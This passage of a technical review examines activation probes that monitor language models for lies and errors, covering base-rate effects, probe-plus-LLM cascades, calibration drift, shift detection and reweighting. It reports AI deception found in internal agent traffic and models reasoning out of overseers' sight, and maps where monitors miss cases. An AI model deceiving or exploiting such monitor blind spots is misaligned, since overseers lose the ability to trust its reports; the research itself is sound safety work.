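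Dilution would probably affect truth probes at much shorter lengths. Replies in ShareChat average 1,115 tokens, so a 15-token false claim makes up about 1.3% of a reply of average length. Averaging over the whole answer helped truth probes transfer in the ProbeDrift experiments, but the "long" answers there had only about 38 words. Using the highest score instead would bring back the false alarms. A probe with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim would flag about 39% of entirely accurate replies containing 50 claims.

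The Gemini paper included one test related to truth, using TruthfulQA and the open model Gemma 2 9B. With training and test examples from the same dataset, a standard attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and a logistic regression from earlier work had 0.93. The choice of design made little difference when inputs didn't get longer between training and use, so this test couldn't help a developer choose a design for long conversations.

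### From synthetic prompts to natural conversations

Probes for "high-stakes" interactions, such as a user asking a general-purpose chatbot for medical advice, gave a more encouraging result. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained their probes only on prompts written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets. Five of these contain text written by people, including conversations with an assistant, medical notes and posts about mental health. The abstract of the workshop version reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on such data. The probes used one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and did about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the compute.

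This is evidence that a probe can transfer from artificial prompts to natural ones, but the transfer was easier than it would be to live traffic. GPT-4o wrote the training prompts and also labelled the test examples, so the meaning of "high-stakes" hardly changed between the two. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found high agreement. They also removed every example that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, or for which its rating was uncertain. A deployed monitor would have to score those borderline cases.

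Simple averaging was among the best methods here, which seems to contradict the Gemini results. The difference is probably because these inputs were much shorter and because whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on most of its words. Probes that used only the last token did consistently badly. A truth probe has to detect both answers that are wrong throughout and answers that contain one wrong date.

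Chat formatting can dilute an average too. Bajwa and Poesio trained high-stakes probes on the same synthetic prompts and found that the chat template's markers and other fixed text made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. They left this text out of the average. It is the same for both classes, so including it would shrink the difference between high and low stakes by about half. Longer conversations have proportionally less fixed text, so the scores of a probe that averages over all tokens could also shift with conversation length.

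Despite the AUROC above 0.91, the probes missed many cases at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither could be the only monitor where false alarms affect users directly.

Adding only 32 labelled examples from the target data, half of them high-stakes, clearly improved the probes' average AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 target examples. A balanced set like this is harder to collect when the behaviour to detect is rare. If 1% of answers are lies, a developer who labels answers at random has to check about 1,600 of them to find 16 lies, half of a 32-example set.

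### What rare lies do to a good probe

All six test sets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. Real traffic is rarely so balanced. When the cases a probe is meant to detect are rare, as in the earlier example of 100 lies among 100,000 replies, most alarms can be false. How many are false depends heavily on the false positive rate.

Suppose a model gives a million answers, 1% of which are lies, and a probe catches 90% of the lies. The probe correctly flags 9,000 answers, and the number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate on the 990,000 honest answers.

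| False positive rate | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

In general, if a share π of answers are lies, the probe catches a share *t* of them and its false positive rate is *f*, then

share of flags that are right = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

When lies are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on the false positive rate than on the share of lies caught. At a 5% false positive rate, catching 100% of lies instead of 90% raises the share of correct flags only from 15% to 17%. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 5% is easy to miss on a balanced test set, where it lowers that share only from 99% to 95%.

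The high-stakes probe catches 43% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. By the same formula, 98% of its flags would be correct on balanced data, but only 30% would be correct if one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes.

The rate of deliberate deception may be below 1%. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news summary of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, deception affected less than 1% of that traffic. The figure includes only deception that a language-model monitor found, and coding agents may deceive more or less often than chatbots. Ordinary mistakes are much more common than lies, so probing for incorrect answers is easier in this respect.

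### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Developers can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm only triggers a second check. In a cascade, the probe scores every input and a slower, more expensive language model examines the doubtful ones. The Gemini team used two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the input as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats it as harmful.
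- If the score is between the two, a language model reads the input and decides.

To choose the thresholds, the team started by sending every validation example to the language model. They then let the probe decide more of the cases, starting with the lowest and highest scores and moving inward. Each time, they chose the step that added the least error per language-model call avoided. Letting the probe decide sometimes reduced the error, because the language model also makes mistakes.

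When the probe sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together had a lower error rate than either alone. A cascade of this kind could have a lower error rate than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

McKenzie and colleagues also got better results by combining a probe with a language model than by using either alone with the same amount of compute. In some cases the language model improved the results even though it was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But their method of choosing doubtful cases, which sent the language model the inputs with probe scores closest to the median, would not work unchanged on real traffic. The median is near the boundary between the classes when half the examples are high-stakes, but when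 only 1% are, it is the score of a typical harmless conversation, so the method would send the language model cases that were never in doubt.

A cascade, in which a language model checks the answers the probe flags, can greatly increase the share of correct flags in the example with a million answers. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe flags 58,500 answers. Suppose the language model reads them and confirms 90% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers. That leaves 8,100 lies and 2,475 honest answers, so 77% of the remaining flags are correct, up from 15%. The language model reads fewer than 6% of all answers, but the system now catches 81% of lies instead of 90%.

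This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for truth. A language model can usually recognize a request for help with a cyberattack from its text, but it cannot always recognize a false answer that way. If it shares the first model's misconceptions, it will dismiss some of the probe's correct alarms. Giving it a search tool could help with public facts, but not with claims about what the first model did or intended.

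Several companies nevertheless use probes in this way. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, describes an Anthropic system for detecting misuse that combines activations from all layers and examines both the user's message and the reply, whereas Google's misuse probe uses one middle layer and only the input. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, two further stages of automated investigation and a human response. That system monitors OpenAI's own models for misaligned behaviour, which is closer to lie detection than monitoring for misuse is, but still differs from checking whether an answer is true.

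Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on methods that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Unlike truth probes, they produce a description that a person can check. Lindsey adds that the need for internal monitors is growing because recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This weakens any second stage that only reads text, so a cascade may become less useful for detecting deception just as developers come to depend on it more.

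### Probabilities that stop being right

A cascade works best if a score means the same thing from week to week. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 70% of answers scored 0.7 are wrong. A change in how often the model makes mistakes can alone make calibration fail, even when the ranking remains good.

Suppose 35% of a model's answers are wrong, including half of those that a probe scores at 0.5. The model then improves, and only 10% of its answers are wrong. If this is pure label shift, the probe's AUROC stays the same, but only 17% of the answers with a score of 0.5 will be wrong, so the scores are much too high.

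*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a probe that detects claims unsupported by a supplied document. A second model, the observer, reads the document, the question and the response. The probe is a logistic regression on the observer's activations, averaged over the tokens of the response. Because it doesn't need activations from the model that wrote the response, it can check text from any model, including commercial ones.

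They trained it on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth and tested it on another 2,700 from the same six models. Of the test responses, 34.9% contained an unsupported claim. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers. Within single tasks it ranged from 0.770 to 0.880, so the JSON shortcut that inflated earlier RAGTruth results explains little of these. All of the responses came from the benchmark rather than from user traffic.

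The probe's scores were reasonably well calibrated on the whole test set. The average gap between the scores and the actual frequencies was 0.073 to 0.088, and the default threshold of 0.5 was close to the best one. The gap reached 0.121 on individual tasks. The best probe's F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, was 0.763 on the whole test set. F1 at the default threshold fell to about 0.40 on two of the six models, where only about 10% of responses contained an unsupported claim.

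Much of that fall could come from the lower error rate alone. A probe that catches 80% of errors with a 20% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.74 when 35% of responses contain an error, but 0.44 when 10% do. The two more accurate models may also make subtler errors, but we can't tell from the F1 scores whether they do.

The ranking also got worse when Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran the observer at a different numerical precision from the one they had used in training. The AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Companies often lower a model's precision to save money, and each such change could affect a truth probe that uses the deployed model's own activations.

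## Detecting shift and estimating accuracy without labels

A truth probe can get worse without any visible sign when a model's users, prompts or numerical precision change. Developers could measure the loss with labelled data, but labels are expensive, while a deployed model produces unlabelled activations with every reply. Developers can use those activations to test whether the inputs have changed, but to establish whether the probe still works, they must also make assumptions that the activations cannot confirm.

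### Comparing two batches of activations

A two-sample test measures how plausible it is that two sets of data come from the same distribution. Suppose a developer has 1,000 activations from template sentences and 1,000 from recent chats. The classifier version of the test needs no truth labels:

1. Label every template activation 0 and every chat activation 1.
2. Train a classifier on half of each set to tell the two apart.
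3. Apply it to the remaining 1,000 activations and count the correct answers.
4. Calculate how often pure guessing would do as well.

Guessing gets about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16. If the classifier gets 560 right, the two sets almost certainly differ, because guessing would get that many right less than once in 10,000 attempts. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes using the classifier's probabilities instead of its number of correct answers. If the samples are equal in size and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, an activation with a 0.8 probability of coming from the chats is four times as common in chats as in templates.

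Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs no trained classifier. It starts from a measure of similarity between two activations,

*k*(*h*, *h*′) = exp(−‖*h* − *h*′‖² / σ),

which is near 1 for close pairs and near 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets what counts as close. The test statistic is

MMD² = (average similarity within templates) + (average similarity within chats) − 2 × (average similarity between a template and a chat).

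If these averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, MMD² is 0.3. It would be close to 0 for two sets from the same distribution. To judge whether 0.3 is large, the developer shuffles the "template" and "chat" labels many times and recalculates MMD² after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that high, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on two sets of small images, which they altered with noise, rotations and other changes. They also tried comparing only the outputs of a classifier already built for another purpose. For a truth probe, this would mean comparing the distribution of its scores on templates with that on chats. The table gives the share of changes that each method detected at the 5% level.

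| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of an existing classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, after an untrained network compressed the images | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| MMD on the raw images | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell the sets apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The rates look low because many of the changes were slight. With 1,000 images, the existing classifier's outputs revealed 96% of the large changes. They revealed only 54% of changes that affected a tenth of the images, which is a concern for a monitor whose traffic changes gradually.

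A test on the probe's scores takes little compute and needs few samples, but it can miss the worst failures. In the theory section's two-feature example, the probe gets every negated sentence wrong, yet affirmative and negated sentences have such similar scores that a little random scatter could hide the shift. A test on the full activations would detect the shift easily. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out more generally that two-sample tests can give different results for different representations of the same data.

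### Alarms without harm

Tests on full activations have the opposite weakness, because they also detect harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of objects turned by 0 to 175 degrees and tested it on the same objects turned by 180 to 355 degrees. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had treated the two sets as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this difference was also harmless.

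Templated statements and chats differ greatly. Turn markers alone may let a classifier separate them almost perfectly, even at layers where Sturgeon's team found that the probe still works. A developer who compares live traffic with templated statements will therefore get an alarm every day, whether or not the probe works.

A developer learns more by comparing live traffic with an earlier sample of chats on which someone has checked the probe. An alarm then means that the traffic has changed since the check, for example because users have started writing in another language. The developer can often find out what changed by looking at the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, but this doesn't show whether the change affects the probe's accuracy.

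### Judging one input at a time

A monitor may need to decide whether to trust the probe on a single conversation. A common approach is to measure how far the activation *h* lies from a set of familiar ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

*d*(*h*) = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)].

Here *μ* is the average of the familiar activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, so the formula measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. For example, if two independent numbers in an activation have standard deviations of 1 and 10, being 10 above average gives a distance of 10 on the first and 1 on the second. With 4,096 numbers per activation, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and the estimate has no inverse unless the developer has more than 4,096 examples. Developers therefore usually compress the activations or simplify Σ first.

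A distance needs a threshold, and conformal prediction provides one without assuming any particular shape for the data. The developer sets aside *M* familiar inputs that played no part in estimating *μ* and Σ, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of set-aside inputs at least as distant as the new one) / (*M* + 1).

If 9 of 999 set-aside inputs are at least as distant as the new input, *p* is 0.01. Flagging every input with *p* of 0.05 or less flags at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the set-aside and new inputs were equally likely to arrive in any order. Traffic that drifts over time violates this assumption.

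### SCOPE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, combined a conformal threshold with a test for whole streams of requests. They wanted a language-model service, such as a shop assistant, to turn away requests outside its purpose, such as questions about medicine. Their method has four steps:

1. At each layer, fit a logistic regression that separates supported from unsupported requests, using the prompt's last token. Keep the layer with the highest AUROC on further labelled examples.
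2. Choose a threshold that about 5% of fresh supported requests exceed, and reject any request above it. With *M* fresh requests, the probability of rejecting a supported one is at most ε̄ = 0.05 + 1/(*M* + 1).
3. Keep a running score that starts at 1. Multiply it by *p*₁/ε̄ after each rejection and by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − ε̄) after each acceptance, where *p*₁ is a rejection rate chosen in advance to represent shifted traffic, 0.30 by default.
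4. Declare a shift if the running score reaches 100.

When *M* is large, a rejection multiplies the score by 6 and an acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74, so three rejections in a row are enough to declare a shift. On ordinary traffic, the average multiplier is at most 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74, or about 1. If the rejection rate stays at or below ε̄, the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

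This protection against false alarms makes the test slow to detect small shifts. With the default settings, the score tends to grow only if the gate rejects more than about 15% of requests, so a rise in the rejection rate from 5% to 10% would usually go unnoticed. The limit on wrong rejections holds only on average over possible calibration samples. In five datasets, the measured rate of wrong rejections ranged from 1.1% to 8.6%.

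Li and colleagues also replaced the logistic regression with a Mahalanobis distance at the same layer. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the share of new requests that the gate rejected.

| Service | New requests | Logistic regression | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Translation text | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 100% |
| Travel | Banking | 0.98 / 94% | 0.99 / 92% |
| Newsgroup topics | Questions of logical inference | 0.75 / 40% | 0.84 / 0% |
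| Banking | Unsupported banking requests | 0.45 / 4% | 0.70 / 18% |
| Banking | Paraphrases of supported requests | 0.60 / 13% | 1.00 / 100% |
| Sentiment | More of the same | 0.50 / 6% | 0.50 / 5% |

The Mahalanobis gate rejected every paraphrase, although Qwen2.5-14B had written them to keep the original meaning, and it accepted 82% of the banking requests that the service did not support. Distance in activation space evidently reflected wording more than meaning. In the newsgroup row, a distance with an AUROC of 0.84 rejected nothing at its threshold, which is a familiar problem with thresholds.

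SCOPE did not test truth probes, and unsupported requests are not necessarily the ones a probe gets wrong. A developer could train the same kind of gate to separate inputs that a truth probe gets right from those it gets wrong, but would need truth labels for both.

### Two worlds with the same activations

A better detector would not remove the underlying limit. The two-feature probe from earlier was trained only on true sentences at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). If new activations arrive at (1, −3) and (−1, 3), either the first number or the second could be the one that encodes truth.

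| New activation | Probe's score | Label if the first number encodes truth | Label if the second number encodes truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | −8, so "false" | True | False |
| (−1, 3) | 8, so "true" | False | True |

Two possible worlds can fit every training label and contain the same new activations, even though the probe is right about all of those activations in one world and wrong about all of them in the other. Any method that uses only the training data and the unlabelled activations must give the same estimate of accuracy in both worlds, so it will be badly wrong in at least one.

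Anyone who reads "Paris is not in China" and decides that it is true has labelled it, even though the text alone is enough to settle whether it is true, because the sentence is true in any world.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the developer's assumptions leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. Label shift and covariate shift with overlap are two such assumptions. They can give different accuracy estimates for the same data, and the data may not show which assumption to use.

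For example, suppose half the statements in a labelled training set are false, and a probe flags 90% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. It therefore flags 60% of the set and has an error rate of 20%. In deployment, it flags only 36% of statements.

- Under label shift, the probe still flags 90% of false statements and 30% of true ones. The drop in flags then implies that 10% of the statements are false, and the error rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 28%.
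- Under covariate shift in the probe's verdicts, a flag is still wrong 25% of the time and the absence of a flag 12.5% of the time, as in training. The error rate is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 17%.

Counting more flags would make each estimate more precise without bringing them together.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues nevertheless developed a practical method, average thresholded confidence, that often works. It assumes that the link between low confidence and mistakes survives the shift:

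1. On labelled data from the original distribution, measure the classifier's error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the same share of those examples falls.
3. On unlabelled new data, take the share of examples below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

If a probe misclassifies 5% of templated statements and 5% of its classifications there have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 12% of its classifications on chats fall below that threshold, its estimated accuracy on chats is 88%.

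On image and text datasets with altered or newly collected inputs, the estimates were mostly within six percentage points of the true accuracy. The errors were much larger when the new images showed kinds of object missing from training, such as new types within a known category. Across four such datasets, one version of the method had average errors of 7 to 18 points, compared with 22 to 30 for averaging the classifier's confidence. Real chats probably resemble this harder case, since they contain many kinds of claim that templates lack.

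The method can badly misjudge the two-feature probe's accuracy. Suppose random scatter causes a few mistakes on affirmative sentences, all with scores between −2 and 2, so the threshold lies in that range. Negated sentences score around 8 or −8, so the method would estimate the probe's accuracy on them at nearly 100%, when the true accuracy is close to 0.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the method works in a model with one reliable and one misleading feature. In that model, the misleading feature already points the wrong way in some of the original examples, and only the frequency of such examples changes. A training set made entirely of affirmative sentences contains no such examples.

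### Detecting untruthful answers as anomalies

All of these detectors look for unfamiliar inputs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a detector could flag untruthful behaviour. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". In an addition task, for instance, a model given a "Bob" prompt should accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. They built 12 datasets and trained eight base models separately on each, producing 96 quirky models.

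The detector used truth probes fitted on Alice's easy questions, one at each layer, and joined their outputs into one list of numbers per question. It then measured the Mahalanobis distance of each new list from those for Alice's easy questions. The detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions without using any examples of Bob's behaviour for fitting.

The average AUROC over 11 datasets was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the method used to fit the probes. With linear discriminant analysis, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on eight datasets but only 0.88 on capital cities, 0.83 on school science and 0.79 on book authors.

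This is encouraging, because truth scores from many layers can reveal a conflict that a single layer would miss. Probes in middle layers tended to follow the correct answer even in Bob's prompts, whereas those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. However, Bob's prompts all contain a different name from Alice's, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Results were weaker on capitals and authors, where the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes but the names still differed. This is some evidence that the detector was not just recognising names.

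The experiment also does not settle where to set the threshold. Alice's hard questions may lie well outside the range of her easy ones, so a threshold set on easy questions could flag many honest answers. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested more kinds of detector in a follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They found good results on some tasks, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. They think the approach may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but is not yet ready for high-stakes monitoring.

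### How many labels an audit needs

Labelling a random sample of real traffic requires no assumption about how the inputs have changed. If a probe's error rate is *e*, the probability of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *n* = 300 and *e* = 1%, this is about 5%, so finding no errors in 300 cases gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

This takes little effort, but an overall error rate is a poor measure of how well a probe catches rare lies. If 1% of answers are lies, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. A random sample of 300 answers would contain about three lies, far too few to measure what share the probe catches. Finding 100 lies this way takes about 10,000 labels, and if the probe catches 80 of those lies, the 95% margin of error is still about eight percentage points either way.

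Labelling flagged answers is a much more efficient way to measure false alarms. In the earlier example of a million answers, a probe that caught 90% of the lies at a 1% false positive rate raised 18,900 flags, of which 48% were right. Labelling a random 200 of those flags would estimate that share to within seven percentage points. This does not help measure missed lies, which are among the 981,100 unflagged answers. Only 1,000 of those answers are lies, so finding 100 of them by random sampling would take about 98,000 labels. A developer could plant known lies in the traffic instead, but the probe may catch planted lies at a different rate from real ones.

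Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that look most typical of the new data, as judged by the classifier that separates old data from new. If the original model's accuracy on these inputs is poor, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. The sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so it works better as a warning than as an estimate of the error rate.

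### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Labels from deployment can also help explain a drop in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the drop into parts due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. The method compares the training and deployment data on the inputs they share.

To find those inputs, they train a classifier to tell the datasets apart. With equal-sized samples, each template example gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of being a chat, and each chat example gets its probability of being a template. Examples that the classifier can confidently place therefore count for little. A probe's error rates might look like this:

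| Data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Templates | 5% |
| Templates, weighted towards inputs shared with chats | 8% |
| Chats, weighted towards inputs shared with templates | 20% |
| Chats | 30% |

Of the 25-point rise in error, 3 points come from a larger share of the kinds of inputs that were already hard among the templates. Another 12 come from more errors on inputs similar to those in the templates, and fixing these may require different features. The last 10 come from inputs that are rare or absent among the templates, for which new labelled examples from chats are the natural remedy.

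Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts employment from census data. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% in Maryland. Using the method, they attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. They had deliberately left education, which differs between the states, out of the inputs. Adding it raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

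The split is reliable only if the templates and chats overlap. If the classifier can tell nearly all of them apart, the two middle rows of the table depend on a handful of borderline examples, and the attribution means little. The method also allows using the probe's score as the input instead of the full activation. This would restore some overlap, but it can also make missing overlap look like a changed relation, as in the two-feature example.

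### What to do after an alarm

When an input looks unfamiliar, a monitor can withhold the probe's verdict, pass the case to a person or a language model, or rely on another signal. Withholding the verdict is safe only if someone treats the case as unresolved. If a conformal gate sets aside 5% of a million answers and the software counts them as "no alarm", the 50,000 most unusual answers go unchecked. Passing them on, as in the cascades described earlier, avoids this problem but costs more as traffic drifts away from the reference data.

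Stacey and colleagues tested a gradual fallback to token probability, which they call Hybrid Back-Off. For each new answer, they calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the probe's training data and find its rank *R* among the training distances, from near 0 for the closest to near 1 for the most distant. The weight on token probability is

*R* + 0.5 if *R* is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

The probe gets the remaining weight. The two signals get almost equal weight for an answer closer than nearly all the training examples, while at *R* = 0.3 token probability gets 80% and the probe gets 20%. The method ignores the probe for answers beyond the median training distance. This is very cautious, since about half of the answers from the original distribution would also lie beyond that point.

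On short answers in Llama-3.1-8B, the combined method had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data, compared with 0.63 for the probe and 0.57 for token probability. When the probe's training data came from many other datasets, the combined method scored 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the probe and 0.57 for token probability. After the three other shifts, it scored 0.57, the same as token probability alone. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored slightly lower than token probability when the probe's training data came from many other datasets (0.61 compared with 0.64).

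The method therefore does much better than the probe, but most of the gain comes from no longer using the probe. Distance is also an imperfect measure of harm, so the method will ignore a probe even when it still works on unfamiliar wording. Because the method ranks uncertainty scores across the whole test set, a live monitor would need a stored set of earlier scores to rank each new answer against.

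On long answers, where token probability is uninformative, the method had a PRR of 0.20 in Llama on familiar data, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone, and it was close to chance after every shift. For replies of the length that users usually see, a monitor that flags its probe as unreliable would have to send the case to another reviewer or leave it undecided.

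## Reweighting the training data and other corrections

When deployment data differ from the training data, a developer can try to repair a truth probe instead of withholding its outputs. Importance weighting uses unlabelled prompts from deployment, which are easy to collect, to set how much each labelled training example counts. This works if the change is a covariate shift and the training data overlap with the deployment data, but templated statements and real chats hardly overlap.

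### Weighting the training loss

Fitting a probe means minimizing its average loss ℓ, a number that is high when the probe's output disagrees with the label. The usual fit minimizes the average over the training data, but the developer cares about the average in deployment. The importance weight of an input *x* connects the two:

r(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x).

Kimura and Hino give the derivation, which takes three lines when written as a sum over all inputs and labels:

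average of r(x) · ℓ in training = Σ p_train(x) · p(y | x) · [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] · ℓ(x, y)

= Σ p_deploy(x) · p(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

= average of ℓ in deployment.

The second line cancels p_train(x), which requires p_train(x) to be above zero wherever p_deploy(x) is (the overlap condition). The third line holds only if p(y | x) is the same in deployment as in training (the covariate shift assumption).

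Suppose 5% of the training sentences are negated, compared with 50% in deployment. Each negated sentence then gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each affirmative one gets 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53. In the theory section's two-feature example, the average true sentence in this training set is at (1, 2.7) and the average false one is at (−1, −2.7). An unweighted difference-of-means probe therefore points along (1, 2.7) and misclassifies every negated sentence. Weighting moves the averages to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the probe no longer uses the association feature and classifies every sentence correctly.

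The cost is more random error, because the few negated sentences now carry half the total weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ rᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ².

With 950 affirmative and 50 negated sentences, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263. The 1,000 sentences are therefore only as informative as about 190 equally weighted ones, and the random error in the averages is about 2.3 times as large as it would be with equal weights.

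A developer can use the same weights to estimate the error rate of a finished probe. If a probe misclassifies 2% of held-out affirmative sentences and 60% of negated ones, its error rate is 4.9% on the training mixture and 31% after weighting. Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which weighted estimates were consistently too low, so the developer should treat these estimates as optimistic.

### Estimating the weights

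A developer can estimate the ratio r(x) without knowing either distribution. The simplest way is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs, as in a two-sample test. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability *s* of coming from deployment, then

r(x) = s / (1 − s).

In a sample of 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 deployment sentences, 500 of the 550 negated sentences come from deployment. An accurate classifier therefore gives a negated sentence a 0.909 probability of coming from deployment, and the formula gives it a weight of 10. For an affirmative sentence, the probability is 500/1,450, or 0.345, and the weight is 0.53.

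Kernel mean matching skips the classifier and chooses the weights directly. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, write it as

minimize ‖ (1/n) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖², with each βᵢ between 0 and a cap B.

The βᵢ are the weights of the *n* training inputs, the x′ⱼ are the *m* deployment inputs, and Φ(x) is the list of features implied by a similarity measure such as the one used in maximum mean discrepancy. The method therefore makes the weighted training set as similar to the deployment inputs as possible, according to that measure. Another method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), fits a function for r(x) by maximizing the average of log r(x) over deployment inputs while keeping the average of r(x) over training inputs at 1.

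Ratio estimates become much less accurate as the difference between the two distributions grows. Kimura and Hino describe telescoping, which builds a chain of intermediate datasets, estimates the ratio between neighbours and multiplies the results. For a truth probe, the chain could run from bare templates to templates inside chat markers, then to short chats with one claim, and finally to real chats. Telescoping makes a large ratio easier to estimate, but it doesn't add any labelled examples that resemble real chats.

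Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the weights are much easier to estimate when the shift has a single known cause. If only the mix of languages changes, and the prompts within each language stay the same, the weight depends only on how common each language is. The developer can then count the prompts in each language instead of comparing activations with thousands of dimensions.

### Limiting large weights

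Lam and colleagues explain that when few training examples lie where the deployment inputs are, most weights shrink towards zero while a few become huge. This happens even if the developer knows the exact ratio. Two common remedies make the weights more equal. The first raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. The second divides by a mixture of the two distributions:

relative weight = p_deploy(x) / [(1 − λ) · p_train(x) + λ · p_deploy(x)].

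A relative weight can never exceed 1/λ. In the negation example, with λ = 0.5 for both methods, the results are as follows.

| Weights | Affirmative | Negated | Effective sample size | Probe direction | Score of a true negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | (1, 2.7) | −7.1 |
| Relative | 0.69 | 1.82 | 902 | (1, 2.27) | −5.8 |
| Square root | 0.73 | 3.16 | 718 | (1, 1.88) | −4.6 |
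| Full | 0.53 | 10 | 190 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Both compromises keep most of the sample and move the probe in the right direction, but the probe still gets every negated sentence wrong. The power λ would have to exceed about 0.92 to fix this. Flattened weights are more useful when the misleading feature is small or the sample is so small that random error is the greater problem. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that capping the largest weights can also make some models converge faster, if the developer chooses the cap well.

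Lam and colleagues reduce the random error in a different way. Their method estimates an average in deployment, such as the share of statements that are false. It first fits a model *g* that predicts the label, then calculates

(average of g over deployment inputs) + (average of r(x) · (y − g(x)) over training inputs).

The large weights now multiply only the model's mistakes, which are usually smaller than the labels themselves.

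### Templates and real chats

If the training set contains no negated sentences, their weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. Every affirmative sentence has the same weight, 0.5, so the weighted probe is identical to the unweighted one and still gets all the negated sentences wrong.

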